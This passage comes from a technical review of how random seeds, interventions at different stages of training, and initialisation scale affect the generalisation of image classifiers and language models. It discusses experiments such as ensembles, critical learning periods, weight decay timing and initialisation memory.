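The same held for single images. One test image was classified correctly by 36.2% of the runs and another by 60.7%. If success on one has no bearing on success on the other, 21.97% of runs should get both right, and 21.83% did. Among the roughly 50 million pairs of test images, only five deviated from this rule by two percentage points or more. (This is independence between images. The correction for chance disagreement assumes something else, namely that two networks err independently of each other.)

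If a share $\varepsilon_i$ of runs gets image $i$ wrong and the errors are independent in this sense, the test error on $n$ images has variance

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

Any variance beyond this comes from some runs being better than others in general. Jordan proved that this excess, multiplied by $n/(n-1)$, is an unbiased estimate of how much the runs would vary on an unlimited supply of similar images.

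| Length of training | Standard deviation of test accuracy | Expected from independent errors | Estimated standard deviation on unlimited images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 epochs | 0.56 points | 0.22 points | 0.52 points |
| 64 epochs | 0.149 points | 0.145 points | 0.033 points |

Some CIFAR-10 networks really were better than others after 4 epochs of training, but fully trained networks were almost equally good. Pairs of fully trained networks still gave different labels to about 5% of the test images, so late divergence on CIFAR-10 changes which images a network gets wrong but hardly changes how many. The 4-epoch runs each completed their own learning-rate schedule, so they are not snapshots of the longer runs.

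### Why calibrated runs disagree

Jordan also explained the size of the spread on a test set. A group of runs is calibrated if the share of runs that predict a label matches how often that label is correct. For example, among the images that 70% of runs label as cats, 70% should be cats.

Suppose that networks classify images as cats or dogs, and that a fraction $q$ of training runs label a particular image a cat. If the runs are calibrated, the image is a cat with probability $q$. A randomly chosen run is wrong if it labels a cat "dog" or a dog "cat", which happens with probability $2q(1-q)$. Two randomly chosen runs disagree with the same probability. Calibrated runs that make any errors must therefore disagree, and their average disagreement equals their average error, a result that Jordan credits to Jiang and colleagues.

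The variance of a single right-or-wrong outcome on this image is $q(1-q)$, half the error rate. If the runs hardly differ in general quality, the variance of the test error is therefore about

$$\frac{\text{average error}}{2n}.$$

For the ten photographs above, this gives a variance of $0.2/20 = 0.01$, or a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 10,000 photographs of the same kind, the standard deviation would be 0.32 points. Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class tasks, made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in different ways. It predicted the spread almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$). With more than two classes, the theory gives only a lower bound, which for the 64-epoch runs is about 0.075 points, half the actual spread.

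Calibration held better on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet in Summers and Dinneen's experiments. Their CIFAR-10 networks had 10.0% error and disagreed on 10.7% of images, close to the equality that calibration predicts. Their ImageNet networks had 28.1% error but disagreed on only 20.7% of images, so they shared more mistakes than calibrated networks would. This mismatch does not affect Jordan's estimate of the general difference in quality, which does not assume calibration.

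### One source of randomness is enough

Summers and Dinneen's finished CIFAR-10 networks disagreed about equally often whichever source of randomness they varied. The spread in accuracy was also similar, with a standard deviation of 0.22–0.25 percentage points when only one source varied, 0.26 points when all of them did, and 0.21 points after a one-bit change to a single initial weight.

The same happened in a small recurrent language model trained on newspaper text. Two runs with different initial weights predicted different next words 17.3% of the time, and two runs that differed by one bit did so 17.7% of the time.

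Jordan confirmed that varying one source of randomness produces about as much variation as varying all of them, but only after long training. After one epoch, varying a single source gave 25–40% less variance than varying the initial weights, data order and augmentation together. After 64 epochs, varying only the initial weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points, compared with 0.160 for all three. It therefore makes little sense to divide the variation between fully trained networks into a share due to initialisation and a share due to data order. Fixing one of them does not make training more repeatable unless everything else is fixed too.

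### Loss and benchmark scores in language models

Language models show a similar pattern in their loss. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the standard deviation was about 0.008 nats, whichever source of randomness varied. A difference of that size changes the average probability of the correct next word-piece by less than 1%. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports a smaller spread, 0.0027, across five runs of a model with 50 million weights.

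Two other papers suggest that data order may matter slightly more than initial weights. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares the training loss of repeated runs over the course of training. The average gap was 0.011 when the initial weights changed and 0.016 when the data order changed. Part of the second gap could arise because runs with different data orders compute their loss on different text at each step. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examines which kinds of text contribute most to learning at each stage of the Pythia models' training. The broad pattern was stable across seeds, but it shifted somewhat more with data order than with initial weights.

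Benchmark scores can vary much more than the loss. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports that randomness alone can move accuracy by 2–4% in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Architecture papers at this scale often report gains of about 2%, which a different seed could erase.

Other experiments look much steadier because they average over many tasks:

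- *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trains a model with 3 billion weights from three seeds, each with new initial weights and a new data order. The average benchmark scores were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5.
- *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeats the last 10% of one run on three different sets of text. The averages were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, but scores on one commonsense test ranged from 63.1 to 64.8. These runs shared the first 90% of training, so separate runs could differ more.

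The size of a benchmark may explain much of this. Suppose a test has 1,000 two-choice questions and the models get 40% of them wrong. Jordan's formula then gives a standard deviation of 1.4 points even if all the models are equally good. Gaps of 2–4 points between the highest and lowest scores in several runs would be unsurprising. Averaging ten such tests would cut the standard deviation to about 0.45 points, if luck on one test is unrelated to luck on another. Nobody has shown that language models meet the formula's assumptions, so this is only a rough guide.

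Scores also fluctuate between neighbouring checkpoints of a single run. *Signal and Noise* (2025) therefore averages the last few checkpoints of each run before comparing seeds, so that these fluctuations aren't mistaken for differences between runs.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Runs that perform equally well on familiar inputs can perform differently on unfamiliar ones. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet and estimated how much their accuracy would vary if they were tested on unlimited images of each of five kinds.

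| Test images | Estimated standard deviation between runs |
| --- | --- |
| ImageNet validation images | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2, a new sample meant to match the original | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet, a shifted set of photographs | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R, which includes many sketch-like images | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 points |

The differences on sketches are about eight times as large as on ordinary validation images. They are still modest. Among 50 runs, one would expect to find a pair more than one point apart. The runs that did better on sketches were not better at unfamiliar images in general. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch was weakly related to accuracy on ImageNet-R ($R^2 = 0.14$), which contains similar pictures, but unrelated to accuracy on ObjectNet.

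Language tasks can produce far larger differences. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned one pre-trained BERT model 100 times on MNLI, a dataset where the task is to decide whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in their data order and in the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

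They then tested the models on HANS, a dataset that tests whether models rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This fails when the subject and object are swapped, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Guessing would score 50%.

| Test | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
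| MNLI, new examples like the training data | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, all pairs where the shared-words shortcut fails | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| HANS, passive sentences | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Chance errors on individual sentences cannot explain a spread this wide. If errors on 1,000 sentences were independent, the standard deviation would be at most 1.6 points, but it was 17 points for sentences with swapped subjects and objects. Each model's errors on these sentences must therefore be correlated, as they would be if the model applied a rule more or less consistently. All 100 models failed on passive sentences, however, so that weakness did not depend on the seed.

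Although the models differed unusually widely on HANS, they were unusually alike on the standard MNLI examples, where any two gave the same label 93.1% of the time. Their 6.9% disagreement rate is less than half their error rate of about 16%. All 100 models got the same 526 of 9,815 examples wrong, and some of those examples probably have incorrect labels.

### Basins that match different rules

McCoy and colleagues suspected that training could end in any of many equally attractive minima. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues tested this on the same 100 models in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. They measured the loss on ordinary MNLI examples along straight lines between the models' weights. They found no large loss barrier between models that did well on the shared-words sentences, or between models that did badly on them, but there was a large barrier between the two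 groups.

They sorted the models into groups using the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any segment of the line. Suppose the losses at five evenly spaced points are 0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5. The line as a whole has no barrier, because the loss never rises above its value at the two ends. But the segment between the second and fourth points has a barrier of 0.1, so the convexity gap is 0.1.

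Models in the larger group relied on grammatical structure, though they still used faulty shortcuts based on it. Models in the smaller group treated a sentence as an unordered collection of words. A model's group predicted its HANS accuracy much better than the sharpness of its minimum (how steeply the loss rises around it) did.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes sorting the models by HANS accuracy as essentially equivalent to sorting them by basin. This is slightly overstated, because Juneja and colleagues found a continuous relationship in which models near the edge of one group behaved somewhat like the other group. The two groups also differed in accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples, so the standard test showed some of the difference between them.

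Longer fine-tuning did not bring all the models to the same rule. On a second task, recognising whether two questions mean the same thing, some models near the edge of the shortcut group moved towards the better group, while models near the centre of either group moved further into that group. Researchers may therefore be able to predict early in fine-tuning which rule a model will end up with.

The training data also affect how much the result depends on the seed. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) studies small models that learn grammatical tasks such as turning statements into questions. Sentences with one clause nested inside another push models towards the grammatical rule, while simpler sentences favour a rule based on word order. With an intermediate mix of the two, runs from different seeds can settle on different rules or keep switching between them. Much of the seemingly random variation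 between seeds may therefore come from data that fit two rules about equally well.

### When equal test accuracy is enough

A test score is an average over one kind of input, so rare cases have little effect on it. If sentences with swapped subjects and objects made up 0.5% of a test set, a model that got none of them right and a model that got 66% right would differ by only 0.33 points overall. The 100 BERT models differed by up to 1.2 points on MNLI, so a 0.33-point difference would not stand out.

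The variation is mostly harmless if future inputs resemble the test set, the runs have converged to equal quality, and only the overall error rate matters. Disagreement on 5% of images makes little difference to someone counting animals in a large photo archive. It matters more if each label decides something about a person, because the seed then determines who gets the wrong decision.

The second condition can fail even on familiar inputs. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated variation in real quality between runs was only 0.21 points. For the larger model, which is known for unstable fine-tuning, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points. Training several times and keeping the run that does best on a validation set is therefore worthwhile for the larger model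 but nearly useless for the smaller one.

### What ensembles gain from disagreement

Any improvement from averaging the predictions of separate runs in an ensemble is direct evidence that the runs computed different functions, because averaging identical predictions would change nothing.

Of the images that 70% of calibrated runs call cats, 70% are cats. A single run is right on $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 58\%$ of these images. The majority vote of a large group of runs is always "cat", which is right on 70%. On images that split the runs evenly, as in the first example, the majority vote is no more accurate than a single run.

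Summers and Dinneen found that averaging two CIFAR-10 networks raised accuracy by 1.82 points, and that the gain was the same when the two differed by only one bit at the start. Going from two networks to four added 0.89 points, and going from four to eight added 0.43. Each doubling added about half as much as the one before, so if that pattern continued, the total gain over a single network would approach about 3.6 points. On ImageNet, accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of only 0.10 points, yet averaging two networks added 1.94 points.

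Networks that vary more can gain more from averaging. Jordan lowered the average accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 87.5% either by removing augmentation or by removing 80% of the training images. Without augmentation, the variance in accuracy between runs was 3.5 times as high, and a large ensemble reached 91.2%, compared with 89.8% for an ensemble of the networks trained on fewer images.

Ensembles also help language models when training text is scarce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, a model with 300 million weights reached a loss of 3.57 after repeated passes over 200 million tokens. The estimated limit for a single model as its size increases was 3.43. An ensemble of three 300-million-weight models beat that limit, and the estimated limit as more of these models are added was 3.34. Varying either the initial weights or the data order alone gave most of the benefit, and data order helped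 somewhat more.

One explanation, from Allen-Zhu and Li, is that data often contain several features that are each enough to classify most examples. A single network tends to learn only some of these features, and which ones it learns varies from run to run. An ensemble can then use them all.

Averaging the weights of these models instead of their predictions gave close to random scores on benchmarks, as one would expect if the separate runs had ended in different basins. But after continued pre-training from a shared model, averaging the weights worked slightly better than averaging the predictions.

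### Traces of the seed

Finished models can also keep traces of their seed that have no obvious effect on performance. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) shows that a transformer's random initial weights already make it favour some tokens over others. The method detects these preferences later by feeding a model sequences of random numbers in place of words and recording which parts of its final internal output are consistently high. Two checkpoints with matching patterns probably come from the same initialisation. According to the paper, the pattern remains detectable throughout training.

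The seed can also leave traces in the text a model writes. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) trains classifiers to tell which model wrote a passage, including models that differ only in their seed. It attributes the differences to small effects of individual updates that accumulate during training. It also implies that these traces could fade if the models differed only in their seed and were trained for long enough. That would fit the slow reconvergence of the larger Pythia models, although traces in the text and in the internal output need not fade together.

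## Interventions early and late in training

To find out which part of training determines how well a network generalises, researchers change training during one period only and compare the result with an unchanged control. Comparing finished networks shows how much they differ, but not which part of training was responsible.

### Blurred images at the start

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) tested whether neural networks have a critical period, a limited time in which a temporary problem causes permanent harm. Children have such a period for vision, so a child born with a cataract may never see well if doctors remove it too late. The researchers blurred CIFAR-10 images by shrinking them from 32×32 pixels to 8×8 and enlarging them again. They trained a convolutional network on the blurred images for a chosen number of epochs, then on sharp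 images for 160 more. The control network trained only on sharp images, for 160 epochs.

Networks recovered if the blur ended early enough. If it lasted beyond the first 40–60 epochs, they ended with up to three times the control's error. In other runs, the researchers blurred the images for only 40 epochs, at different points in training. The blur did the most harm around epoch 30 and little or no harm late in training.

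Other early changes to the data had quite different effects:

| Change to the early training data | Lasting harm |
| --- | --- |
| Blurred images | Large |
| Random noise in place of images | Smaller than from blur |
| Images turned upside down | Almost none |
| Class labels swapped around | Almost none |

Blurred images seem to do more harm than noise because the network learns to ignore fine detail. After a long blurred period followed by training on sharp images, its first layer still responded only to smooth patterns. Lost training time cannot be the main problem with blur, because noise contains no information about the photographs and still does less harm.

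The learning rate also fell by 3% per epoch, to 16% of its initial value by epoch 60, so the steps might have become too small for recovery. But a critical period also appeared with a constant learning rate, although it lasted longer. Achille and colleagues also found one in a ResNet-18, in a fully connected network on MNIST, and with the Adam optimiser. The damage was greater in deeper networks.

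### Weight decay works early, augmentation at most times

In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) applied the same idea to regularisation, techniques such as weight decay and data augmentation that are meant to improve generalisation. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and switched weight decay on or off at different times, keeping augmentation on throughout. They gave runs with a late change 50 extra epochs to settle.

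| When weight decay was on | Final test result |
| --- | --- |
| Throughout | About 5% error |
| First 100 epochs only | About 5% error |
| From epoch 50 onwards | About 7% error |
| Epochs 0–50 only | 1.92 points more accurate than without it |
| Epochs 25–75 only | 1.39 points more accurate |
| Epochs 50–100 only | 0.24 points more accurate |

Applying weight decay only from epoch 50 onwards gave about the same test accuracy as applying none. The weights still moved when the setting changed, so the network was not stuck, but the new weights gave no better test accuracy.

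These experiments do not fully separate the timing of weight decay from its amount. The shrinkage from weight decay is proportional to the learning rate, which again fell by 3% per epoch, so the window that began at epoch 50 applied only 22% as much shrinkage as the one that began at epoch 0. The difference in amount is unlikely to explain everything, since the late window produced smaller final weights than the early one but worse accuracy. A constant learning rate would settle the question, but Golatkar and colleagues tried only a very low one, and the networks performed too poorly to tell.

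Fifty epochs of augmentation helped about equally at any point in training, but in networks without batch normalisation they helped most in the middle. In this setup, the critical period therefore applies to weight decay and not to regularisation in general.

### The early learning rate and the break-even point

Gradient steps overshoot the bottom of a valley by more and more if its curvature $h$ is too high for the learning rate $\eta$, which happens once

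$$h > \frac{2}{\eta}.$$

Curvature usually rises early in training, so the network eventually reaches this limit. Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, call the moment it first does so the break-even point. They predicted that training would then stay out of more steeply curved regions, so a larger learning rate would lower the peak curvature.

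Their measurements on a small CIFAR-10 network came close to the formula. At a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20 and the measured curvature peaked at 26. At 0.01, the limit is 200 and the peak was 211. Curvature peaked early, when training accuracy was near 60%. However, the researchers kept each learning rate well beyond that point, so the experiment changed more than the early phase. They left the effect on generalisation to later work.

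Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2020), in *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*, took up that question. They measured curvature by the trace of the Fisher information matrix:

$$\mathrm{Tr}(F) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim p(y|x)} \left\| \nabla_w \ln p(\hat y \mid x) \right\|^2.$$

It is large when small changes to the weights change the predictions a lot. With a learning rate 10–30 times too small, this quantity shot up early and the networks overfitted. The researchers then added a penalty on it to the loss and left the learning rate low:

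| Network and dataset | Test accuracy, well-chosen learning rate | Learning rate too small | Too small, with the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 45.9% | 36.9% | 49.9% |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 76.9% | 71.3% | 79.7% |
| Wide ResNet, TinyImageNet | 54.7% | 52.6% | 56.7% |

The penalty more than made up for the bad learning rate, but only if it began early. In tests that introduced it at epochs between 1 and 128, much of the gap remained when it started late, though a short delay sometimes helped slightly.

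They also trained one network with strong regularisation for 20 epochs and another with weak regularisation, then made eight copies of each and trained all 16 with weak regularisation. Copies of the first network ended in flatter regions, so the effect of strong early regularisation lasted after the switch to weak regularisation. But each set of eight copies came from a single network, so the experiment compares only two early runs.

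### What the first 500 steps leave in the weights

In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) intervened on the weights of the pruned ResNet-20 networks described earlier. These networks match the full network only if they start from weights taken slightly after initialisation. Weights from step 500 are late enough, so training must add something useful to the weights in the first 500 steps (1.25 epochs). To find out what, the researchers damaged the step-500 weights in various ways and retrained the pruned networks.

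- Combining the signs (plus or minus) from step 500 with the initial sizes of the weights removed the whole advantage. Combining the sizes from step 500 with the initial signs preserved much of it.
- By step 2,000 the signs mattered about as much as the sizes, although only 9% of them had changed since step 500.
- Shuffling the weights within each layer made the networks no better than if they had started from the initial weights. The useful information therefore lies in which connection has which weight, and not just in the overall mix of values.
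- Random noise did little harm at step 500 until it reached between half and all of the spread of the initial weights. At step 2,000 the networks tolerated more.

The early weights do not depend on having the correct labels. Training the network for 40 epochs to predict an image's rotation prepared it about as well as 500 normal steps, and so did 40 epochs on blurred images with correct labels. Random labels did not help, and training on them for more than 10 epochs did damage.

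Blurred images helped here but did harm in the experiments by Achille and colleagues, which made a different comparison. Here, training on blurred images only had to give better results than random initial weights in a pruned network, whereas Achille and colleagues compared full networks with others that had never been trained on blurred images. Forty epochs is also near the lower end of the range where lasting harm began.

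### "Early" means different things

The periods in these experiments differ in length by a factor of up to 80:

| What depends on timing | When | Share of the run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights from which pruned ResNet-20 networks train well | Steps 500–2,000 (epochs 1.25–5) | 0.8–3% |
| Harm from Mixup | First 10–20 of 500 epochs | 2–4% |
| Recovery from blur | Before epochs 40–60 | 20–27% |
| Benefit from weight decay | First 50–100 of 200 epochs | 25–50% |

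Mixup augments training data by blending pairs of images and their labels. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enlightenment Period Improving DNN Performance*, found that it works better if it starts slightly late. A 34-layer ResNet trained with Mixup throughout averaged 79.87% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Leaving Mixup out for the first 15 epochs raised the average to 80.18%, with 11 runs per setting. A small vision transformer gained 1.42 points on another dataset, with three runs per setting. Pausing Mixup for 20 epochs later in training made no difference.

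The upper limit of this period is less certain. Leaving Mixup out for 20 epochs improved the 34-layer network's result by 0.28 points, while leaving it out for 25 epochs worsened the result by 2.99 points and 45 epochs by only 0.66. A real boundary is unlikely to produce that pattern, but a few failed runs could, and Liu and colleagues report unstable gradients when Mixup starts abruptly.

These periods are not all one phase. Weight decay should be on at the start and Mixup should be off, while ordinary augmentation can be used at almost any time. None of these periods clearly coincides with the point when the final basin becomes fixed, which is about 3% of the way through training for ResNet-20. If ResNet-18 is similar, weight decay still affects its test error long after that point.

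### Large gains can come late

ResNet-20's accuracy rose from just under 80% at step 2,000, when its early changes were largely over, to 91.5% at the end of training. The learning rate dropped tenfold at epochs 80 and 120, and image classifiers often improve abruptly after such drops, but Frankle, Schwab and Morcos did not measure how much of the gain came from them. Golatkar and colleagues tried a constant learning rate, which gave nearly twice the test error of their decaying schedules. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of late decay either, because the decaying schedules also started at a rate 100 times higher.

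A simple model explains why a late cut should help. In a valley with curvature $h$, random batches keep knocking the weights away from the bottom. If the gradient noise has variance $s^2$, the average excess loss settles at

$$\frac{\eta s^2}{2(2 - \eta h)}.$$

With $h = s^2 = 1$, the excess loss is 0.026 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.0025 at 0.01. Lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 removes about 90% of the excess loss without moving the network to a different valley. A low learning rate can therefore be useful late in training even if it would be harmful at the start.

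Grokking shows more clearly that generalisation is not always settled early. A network that groks fits its training examples perfectly but performs badly on new ones for a long time, then improves quickly. Kataria (2026) studied this in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, using small networks that learned addition and division with remainders. Of 356 completed runs with different settings, 297 reached 95% test accuracy within 150,000 steps. The delay between 99% training accuracy and 95% test accuracy ranged from 100 steps to more than 100,000.

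The time to generalise roughly followed

$$T \propto H^{-0.27}\, D^{-2.04}\, \eta^{-0.50}\, \lambda^{-0.64},$$

where $H$ is the width of the network, $D$ the share of all possible examples in the training set, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. Doubling the share of examples made generalisation come about four times sooner, and doubling the weight decay cut the time by 36%.

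Initialisation explained only 1–2% of the variance in the logarithm of this time, but that share depends on how much the other settings vary. A variance of 0.02 from initialisation is 2% of the total if the other settings contribute 0.98, but half of it if they contribute 0.02. Kataria varied the other settings very widely and estimated the effect of initialisation from only ten combinations with five runs each. The paper gives 18% as the largest variation between such runs, but its table lists one combination with 68%. The result shows that initialisation matters little compared with large changes in data and weight decay. It does not measure the effect of the overall scale of the initial weights, which the next section covers.

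One possible reason late weight decay matters in grokking but not in ResNet-18 is that it can shrink the weights much less in ResNet-18. After epoch 100, weight decay alone could shrink the ResNet-18 weights by only about a quarter in the remaining 100 epochs, even allowing for momentum. In the arithmetic networks, with a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1, it could shrink them by 63% every 1,000 steps. However, Kataria kept weight decay constant within each run, so the experiment cannot show when during training it had its effect.

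### Tests in language-model pre-training

*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2026) reports the cleanest recent test in language models, which were given a small amount of artificial data at different times. The data consisted of sequences that add items to a stack and remove them, newest first, and the model had to work out what was left. About 1% of such data before ordinary pre-training raised the F1 score of a model with 135 million weights by up to 3.9 points on questions that require several linked facts. F1 measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100.

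Mixing the artificial data into the ordinary text helped much less, and using it after pre-training did not help at all. A similar task that always removed the oldest item did not help either, so the gain depended on the choice of task. The loss on ordinary text, the usual measure of pre-training, hardly changed and so would not have shown the effect. Shinnick and colleagues tested only models with 135 and 360 million weights, and the larger one gained nothing on one of the three question sets.

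In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) tested whether early data can make later learning harder. They trained models with 100 million to 1 billion weights on either English or another corpus (code, mathematics, German or Finnish) for the first half of training. The second half was the same for both groups, and three quarters of its data was English. At every size, models that began with the other corpus ended with a higher loss on English than models that began with English.

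But the models that did not begin with English also saw much less of it, 37.5% of their training compared with 87.5% for the models that did. The researchers judged that both halves of training were long enough for the loss to level off, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. In small image networks first trained on random labels, the lasting harm almost disappeared as network width increased.

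Starting early also gave better results in two other experiments. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) varies when specialised data enters pre-training and how much of the mix it makes up. A mix with 80% code gave the best results on code when introduced early, but large shares did harm when introduced late. Raising the share from 10% to 30% did not make up for delaying the start from 42 to 84 billion tokens. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that models whose safety training began at 0% or 20% of pre-training were harder to misuse after later fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems. An earlier start can also mean more safety data in total, so timing may not be the only difference.

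The early phase is not always the most important, though. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* estimates that difficult texts do more to move a model towards its final weights in the middle of pre-training than at any other stage. The study measured ordinary runs and did not test the effect of moving these texts to another stage.

### Causes and correlations

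Changing one period of training can show that the change affected the result, but not why. For example, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues varied the learning rate and found that high Fisher information early in training was associated with poor generalisation. Golatkar and colleagues instead varied the timing of weight decay and found that networks with a higher peak in Fisher information were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.92. A high peak therefore cannot in itself be what helps or harms generalisation.

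The penalty experiment is stronger evidence because it changed the quantity directly, but the penalty may work in some other way. When a quarter of the CIFAR-100 training labels were random, the penalty raised VGG-11's accuracy from 41.7% to 60.2%, apparently because it slowed the learning of wrong labels more than the learning of correct ones.

| Claim | Kind of evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Long early blur does lasting harm to image classifiers | Causal, in several architectures |
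| Weight decay helps mainly in the first half of training | Causal for the schedules tested, but timing and dose are partly mixed |
| A penalty on early Fisher information improves generalisation | Causal for the penalty; lower curvature as the reason is unproven |
| The height of the Fisher peak determines generalisation | Correlation only, and its direction varies |
| Specific values in the early weights help later training | Causal, but shown in pruned networks |
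| A little stack data helps small language models most at the start | Causal, for one kind of skill |
| Starting with another corpus makes English harder to learn | An intervention, but the amount of English also changed |

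## Initialisation, architecture and optimiser as sources of generalisation

Changing the seed redraws the initial weights without changing their typical size. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied that size in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*. They trained 9-layer ResNets on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, drawing each initial weight from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_w/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of inputs to the unit. They tried 25 scales $\sigma_w$ between 0.1 and 2.5, with ten seeds each.

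With plain SGD, a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128 images, the networks at every scale fitted more than 99.5% of the training images on average. Their average test accuracy nevertheless ranged from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 left the gap at about 26 points, though with only one run per scale. Other recipes narrowed it:

| Recipe, with batches of 128 images | Gap in test accuracy between the best and worst scale |
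| --- | --- |
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 26.5 points |
| The same with augmentation | 18.9 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 8.1 |
| AdamW | 4.7 |
| Adam | 4.3 |
| Muon | 4.0 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, weight decay 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Standard tuned SGD | 0.0 |

The tuned recipe combined a learning rate of 0.1 with momentum, weight decay of 0.0005 and augmentation. Das and colleagues tested it only at the smallest and largest scales, and it reached 94.2% at both.

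They call this gap initialisation memory. A small gap does not guarantee good generalisation. With batches of 16, Adam's gap was under two points, but its accuracy was 83–84%, compared with 88.1% for SGD at the smallest scale. Part of that difference comes from measuring each network at its lowest validation loss, which Adam reached after about six epochs. By the end of training, Adam was only about a point behind SGD.

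### Large weights also mean small steps

Some of the gap may come from the learning rate. In a layer followed by batch normalisation, multiplying the weights by $c$ leaves the output almost unchanged but divides the gradient by $c$. Each SGD step is then $c$ times smaller while the weights are $c$ times larger, so the relative change is $c^2$ times smaller. Increasing the weight scale from 0.1 to 2.5 therefore makes plain SGD's relative steps 625 times smaller. Adam's relative steps become only 25 times smaller, because its step size hardly depends on the size of the gradient. Weight decay shrinks the weights, which makes the relative steps larger again.

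Relative step size seems to explain much of the gap, though not all of it. If it explained the whole gap, runs with the same ratio $\eta/\sigma_w^2$ should generalise equally well. With batches of 128, a scale of 1.0 and a learning rate of 0.1 gave 84.8%, and a scale of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.001 gave 85.0%. With batches of 16, the same two settings gave 81.1% and 88.1%, but SGD at the higher rate did not fully fit the training images.

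### Measuring how fast training forgets

Das and colleagues explain forgetting with a network that has one input and two weights in a chain, $f(x) = uvx$. If the steps are very small, training never changes the imbalance

$$D = u^2 - v^2.$$

Suppose the target is $f(x) = x$. Training from $(u, v) = (1, 0)$ ends near $(1.27, 0.79)$, and training from $(3, 0)$ ends near $(3.02, 0.33)$. Both networks compute the same function, but their final weights depend on their initial weights.

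Steps of ordinary size do change the imbalance. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the product $uv$, one step gives

$$D_{\text{new}} = (1 - \eta^2 g^2)\,D.$$

With $g = 1$, a learning rate of 0.1 removes 1% of the imbalance per step, while a rate of 0.001 removes 0.0001%. Weight decay removes a fraction of about $2\eta\lambda$ per step. Adaptive methods such as Adam generally change the imbalance by an amount proportional to $\eta$.

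Adding up these effects over $K$ steps gives three measures of forgetting:

$$T_{\mathrm{SGD}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{k<K} \eta_k^2, \qquad T_{L_2} = \lambda \sum_{k<K} \eta_k, \qquad T_{\mathrm{adapt}} = \sum_{k<K} \eta_k.$$

$B$ is the batch size. It appears in the first measure because the random part of $g^2$ shrinks in proportion to $1/B$.

Consider two schedules for plain SGD, both lasting 300 epochs. With 40,000 images and batches of 128, training takes 93,750 steps. At a learning rate of 0.001, the first measure is $93{,}750 \times 0.001^2 / 128 \approx 0.0007$. With batches of 16, training takes 750,000 steps, and at a rate of 0.01 the measure is $750{,}000 \times 0.01^2 / 16 \approx 4.7$, which is 6,400 times as large. The same calculation for the other schedules without weight decay gives:

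| Batch size | Learning rate | Epochs | $T_{\mathrm{SGD}}$ | Gap between scales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 points |
| 128 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.012 | about 26 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.047 | 22.8 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 300 | 0.073 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.78 | 21.9 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 300 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 300 | 469 | 4.5 |

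The gap falls almost steadily as the measure rises, and most of the fall comes after the measure passes about 1. The number of epochs predicts the gap much less well. These figures do not account for the gradual decrease in the learning rate. Including it would lower the 300-epoch values by about 60% without changing their order. Several rows have only one run per scale.

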